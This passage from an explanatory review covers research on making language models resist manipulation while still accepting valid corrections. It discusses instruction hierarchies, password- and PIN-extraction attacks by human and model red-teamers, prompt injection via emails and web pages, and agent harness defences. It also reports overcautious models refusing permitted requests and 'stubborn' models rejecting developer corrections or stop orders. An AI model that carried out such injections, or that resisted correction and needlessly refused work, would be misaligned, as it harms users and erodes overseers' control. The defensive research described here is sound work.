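| Training | Mistral 7B kept a right answer | Mistral 7B accepted a right correction | Llama 3.1 70B kept a right answer | Llama 3.1 70B accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 21% | 63% | 42% | 66% |
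| Resisting only | 65% | 22% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 53% | 59% | 80% | 69% |

Training Mistral only to resist made it keep more right answers but also reject most good corrections. Llama got worse at both keeping right answers and accepting good corrections, perhaps because some versions trained this way stopped answering questions. Training on both kinds of pair made Llama better at both. Calculated as before, its d' rose from about 0.41 to 1.34, while c moved only from −0.09 to 0.18, so most of the gain was in discernment. Mistral's d' also rose, but only from −0.26 to 0.31.

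A test containing only bad persuasion would have favoured the wrong method, which was training the model only to resist. When an opponent argued for falsehoods, the original Llama adopted 61% of them, the version trained on both good and bad persuasion adopted 23%, and the version trained only to resist adopted 15%.

The researchers also studied how a smaller Llama model decided when to switch answers after balanced training. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other speaker's. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned something like the plausibility checking that Mercier describes in people. This works for trivia when the model's probabilities are accurate, but it offers little protection against a falsehood to which the model gives a high probability. It also does not take into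 account why the other speaker is arguing.

Later researchers have also trained models both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) combines examples of both with examples of answering correctly before any persuasion begins. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) divide the reward into five parts, for resisting pressure, following the supplied evidence, staying consistent, not agreeing for the sake of it and being factually correct. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy in five models, by up to 17 percentage points on an outside test with a kind of pressure not used in training. But that figure measures how often models yield to a user's suggestion, so it can't show whether they became better at accepting good corrections.

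### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Balanced persuasion training teaches a model to judge what someone says, but a model can also be trained to consider who is speaking. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the instructions a model receives by source. In OpenAI's current version, system messages rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and the output of tools, such as web pages.

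The model works down from the highest-ranking instructions, following each one only if it is compatible with those above it. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and a web page contains an instruction to book an expensive one, the model should ignore the page's instruction. But taken literally, this rule would have the model follow any instruction on a web page that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one, so a higher-ranking instruction must also forbid this.

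In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-ranking messages over lower-ranking ones. In a typical task, a high-ranking message tells the model not to reveal a PIN, and a second model writes a lower-ranking message to get it to reveal the PIN. The attacking model tests its message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the result. A short program then checks whether GPT-5-Mini's reply broke the rule.

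A model could do well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. The tasks therefore also include harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential, and a model fails these if it refuses.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the higher-ranking instruction (average of 16 tests) | 84.1% | 94.1% |
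| Resisted prompt injection in OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks in CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Complied with permitted requests in TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Preferred to the older model o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

On TensorTrust, a test based largely on guarding passwords, users' attempts to override the system message succeeded 14% of the time before training and 6% afterwards. The model complied with permitted requests about as often as before, so by a rough calculation its discernment (d') rose from about 2.4 to 2.8.

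This improvement depended on the harmless requests. When the researchers left them out, average robustness rose slightly further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but success on permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The researchers think an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues (2025), which also rewards models for following higher-ranking instructions, is more prone to refusing requests needlessly.

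A ranking of instructions determines who may give a model orders, which is different from deciding whom the model should believe. A seller who falsely describes a car as reliable has not given the model an instruction, so the model could follow the ranking perfectly and still buy the car.

### Labelling sources in training text

People learn over time that some sources are reliable. A model might learn this too if each passage in its training text were labelled with its source.

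Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented names for famous people. Each statement, such as one saying that "xyz" means Cleopatra, began with one of two random strings that served as source labels. In the first stage of training, questions and answers about the invented names always agreed with statements that had one label and never with those that had the other. In the second stage, the model read new statements, some with each label, but no questions and answers to show which were true.

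When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model's answers drew more on statements carrying the label that had been reliable. This is closer to trusting a reputation than to rejecting everything unfamiliar. But the difference between the two labels was small. In one test, the model also learned more from a label it had never seen before than from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

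Plainly labelling a document as false may not stop a model trained on it from accepting its claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models could easily recognise such warnings when asked about them, but still treated the false claims as true after training on the documents. The warnings weakened this effect only for the most outrageous claims.

Developers have also added labels to ordinary training text to speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and found that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, while document quality scores made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language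 Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can lower performance when the prompt is short. These three papers measure how well models learn, not whether labels improve discernment or reduce readiness to yield.

### Ratings that do not control actions

A model that has learned to recognise doubtful messages may still act on them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices requesting things such as payments, passwords or schedule changes, each matched with a genuine notice. The models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and a user then asked them to act on it with simulated tools. Even after rating a false notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action 27–99% of the time, depending on the model.

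The table shows how often models acted on false and genuine notices. In some tests, the researchers left out the rating or added a short warning about misinformation.

| Model | False: no rating | False: rating first | False: rating and warning | Genuine: rating first | Genuine: rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
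| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Merely asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The warning made the models' ratings more accurate but did not make their actions more discerning. Gemini's d' fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, and d' also fell for Llama and the two Gemma models. Gemini's c rose from −0.3 to 0.8, which means it became more cautious about all notices.

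The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices to refuse and 249 genuine ones to act on. Both models became less likely to carry out harmful actions in 204 cases adapted from real misinformation and scam texts, although the training affected their performance on legitimate tasks to varying degrees. The protection still depended partly on someone asking for the rating first. Without the rating, it was weaker, and for Llama it varied from one training run to the next.

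### The vigilance harness

A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, deciding what it reads and what happens to its answers. Robinson and colleagues designed one that asks for a rating before every decision and makes the action depend on it. It queries the model three times, in separate conversations:

1. One query reads the adviser's message and reports only which action it recommends.
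2. Another rates that action from −1 (most harmful) to 1 (most helpful) without seeing the message. Call this rating v.
3. The last chooses the best action without seeing the message or the rating.

The harness also keeps a running estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5. After each rating, the harness applies Bayes' rule, treating (1 + v)/2 as the chance of such a rating if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 as the chance if the adviser is harmful. Call the result P. The harness then moves part of the way toward it:

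new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

If the model gives the recommended action a rating of −0.47, the average for harmful advisers, then P is 0.265 and λ falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. If the rating is 0.54, the average for helpful advisers, λ rises to about 0.57.

Finally, the harness compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds without advice. If the adviser and the model favour the same action, the harness takes it. If they disagree, it follows the adviser only when λ is higher than τ. If the model succeeds 70% of the time alone, the harness would therefore choose the model's action over either adviser's in the example.

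The table shows how often agents succeeded, averaged over the six models and three kinds of task described earlier. Agents without an adviser succeeded 71% of the time.

| Defence | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that the adviser may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness prevented most of the damage from harmful advice, far more than the warning did. But it also removed most of the benefit of helpful advice, which raised success over having no adviser by 20 percentage points without the harness and by only three with it. If all failures are equally bad, the harness does better than both trusting every adviser and ignoring every adviser only when between about 32% and 39% of advisers are harmful. Below that range, trusting them all is best, and above it, ignoring them all is best.

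The formula explains why the agent ignores so much good advice. In the buying and code tasks, the agent makes just one decision, so λ changes only once, to 0.5 + v²/4 if the rating v is positive or 0.5 − v²/4 if it is negative. λ therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and it exceeds a τ of 0.7 only if the rating is about 0.9 or higher. The researchers also tried fixed values of τ, and the results fit this calculation.

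| τ | Harmful adviser: buying | Harmful adviser: code | Helpful adviser: buying | Helpful adviser: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 55% | 93% | 100% |
| Model's estimated ability | 67% | 63% | 72% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 67% | 70% | 68% |

The harness always follows the adviser when τ is 0.2 and never does when it is 0.8. At 0.5, it follows any advice with a positive rating. If half the advisers are harmful, this works better in these two tasks than using the model's estimated ability. But in web navigation, a τ of 0.5 lowered success from 71% to 46% with a harmful adviser and from 67% to 33% with a helpful one. The models rated even helpful links there at only 0.05 on average, perhaps because so many websites looked dangerous.

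The harness therefore works only as well as the ratings. In the box-pushing puzzles, where models were worse at recognising bad moves, the simple warning protected them better. The harness's three queries also use more tokens than the warning, but people can inspect the ratings afterwards to see why an agent followed or ignored a piece of advice.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

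In the harness, the adviser's message can select an action only through a rating. A stricter design would not let untrusted text select actions at all. In this design, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan before seeing any outside material. A second model reads web pages and emails but has no tools, and can return only specific details, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software passes these on and checks every action against fixed rules.

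Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill. The plan names the electricity company as the recipient, then has the agent look up the amount due. An email with a hidden instruction to pay someone else can't change the recipient, even if it fools the model that reads it. But a forged bill could still supply a false amount. The design stops hidden instructions from changing which action the agent takes, but it doesn't verify the information the agent uses, so it needs other checks, such as a payment limit.

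It also rules out some useful work. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague requests in an email, the actions have to come from the email. The agent must then either refuse or follow instructions from outside text, perhaps after asking the user to approve each step.

The vigilance harness applies this separation only to the adviser. A seller's own description of a car, for instance, still reaches the queries that rate and choose actions. Tong Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the model itself so that each piece of text carries a signal showing whether it came from the system, the user or another source. This makes the source clearer to the model, but the model must still learn to act on the signal.

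Fixed rules are easiest to apply when a reliable record settles the question. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, customer-service agents had to check a system message before changing an account. Software could make the same check and block any change that failed it, even if a customer had persuaded the model to make that change.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Many human defences depend on dealing with the same people again. Someone who is made a bad offer can build a reputation for refusing such offers, remember who made it and warn others. A model may have no memory of earlier conversations with the same person. *Correction or Manipulation?* starts from the assumption that the model's users have no record of reliability, so the model should give no weight to a claim of expertise that it can't verify.

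Developers can supply some of what models lack by giving them a trusted reference. In a second test by Zscaler, two of the 26 models rated a fake website imitating a cryptocurrency service as legitimate. Mascellino reports that none made that mistake when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. The real site helped these models as familiarity with the company might help a person, without requiring them to distrust every unfamiliar site.

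Attackers can also try again far more easily with a model than with a person. A swindler who fails with one victim has to find another and may be caught by the police first. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and offered them bounties for success.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
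| Original | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained to rank instructions | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained, with a second copy checking its answers | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model succeeded, yet people still broke through on more than a tenth of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of working, an attacker would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of success. Some tasks are probably easier to break than others, so attackers would succeed quickly on those and might never succeed on the rest. The researchers also trained another model to attack this one. Its attacks succeeded more often as training went on, though the success rate rose more slowly when a second copy checked the answers.

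Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will often fool others, even though a trick that fools one person may fail on the next. This similarity can help defenders too, because an update that makes every copy refuse a particular trick may make it unprofitable at once, whereas people become wary of a new swindle one at a time.

Another advantage of models is that they can often check claims quickly and with little effort. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 500 and traps making up 4.8% of offers, refusing every offer was better than accepting them all. Suppose a check catches 95% of traps and wrongly rejects 5% of honest offers. Only about 0.3% of the offers that pass are then traps, well below the 2% threshold. Accepting the offers that pass brings an average of about 7.8 per offer received, so checking is better than refusing everything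 if each check costs less than that.

Retries can undo this advantage. If a swindler can submit 20 versions of each trap and the check has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one version will get through 64% of the time. About 3.3% of the people whose offers pass the check will then be swindlers, and refusing every offer is again the better choice. Limiting attempts may therefore matter as much as the quality of the check.

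Lee's results with longer replies suggest that checking can sometimes replace crude refusal. But the experiments with impossible statistics showed that models don't always check when they can. Pradhan and Goley suggest training models on problems in which some premises are false and the model has to verify them, which would reward checking directly.

### Models that cannot be corrected

Too much resistance also causes harm. *Correction or Manipulation?* points out that an agent that never gives way cannot be corrected. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model they trained only to resist persuasion always disagreed with its debate partner and sometimes refused to answer, which made the pair less accurate. They warn that even balanced training could make models more "stubborn" and harder to control.

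A stubborn person usually affects only the people nearby, who can turn to someone else, but a widely used model that rejects corrections may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations. Some of those corrections may come from its developers, whose messages can look much like a manipulator's from inside a conversation. For example, a developer might tell the model to stop a task because something has gone wrong, and an attacker might send the same instruction to disrupt the work.

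Ranking instructions by their source is a partial answer, because a model can then ignore instructions on a web page while still obeying its developer. It can also follow an order to stop without changing its view of the facts. This works only if the model can tell a real high-ranking message from a fake one. In Guo and colleagues' work, training made the model better at resisting fake system messages. But ranking gives no protection against a mistaken or malicious developer, because it puts the developer's instructions above the user's.
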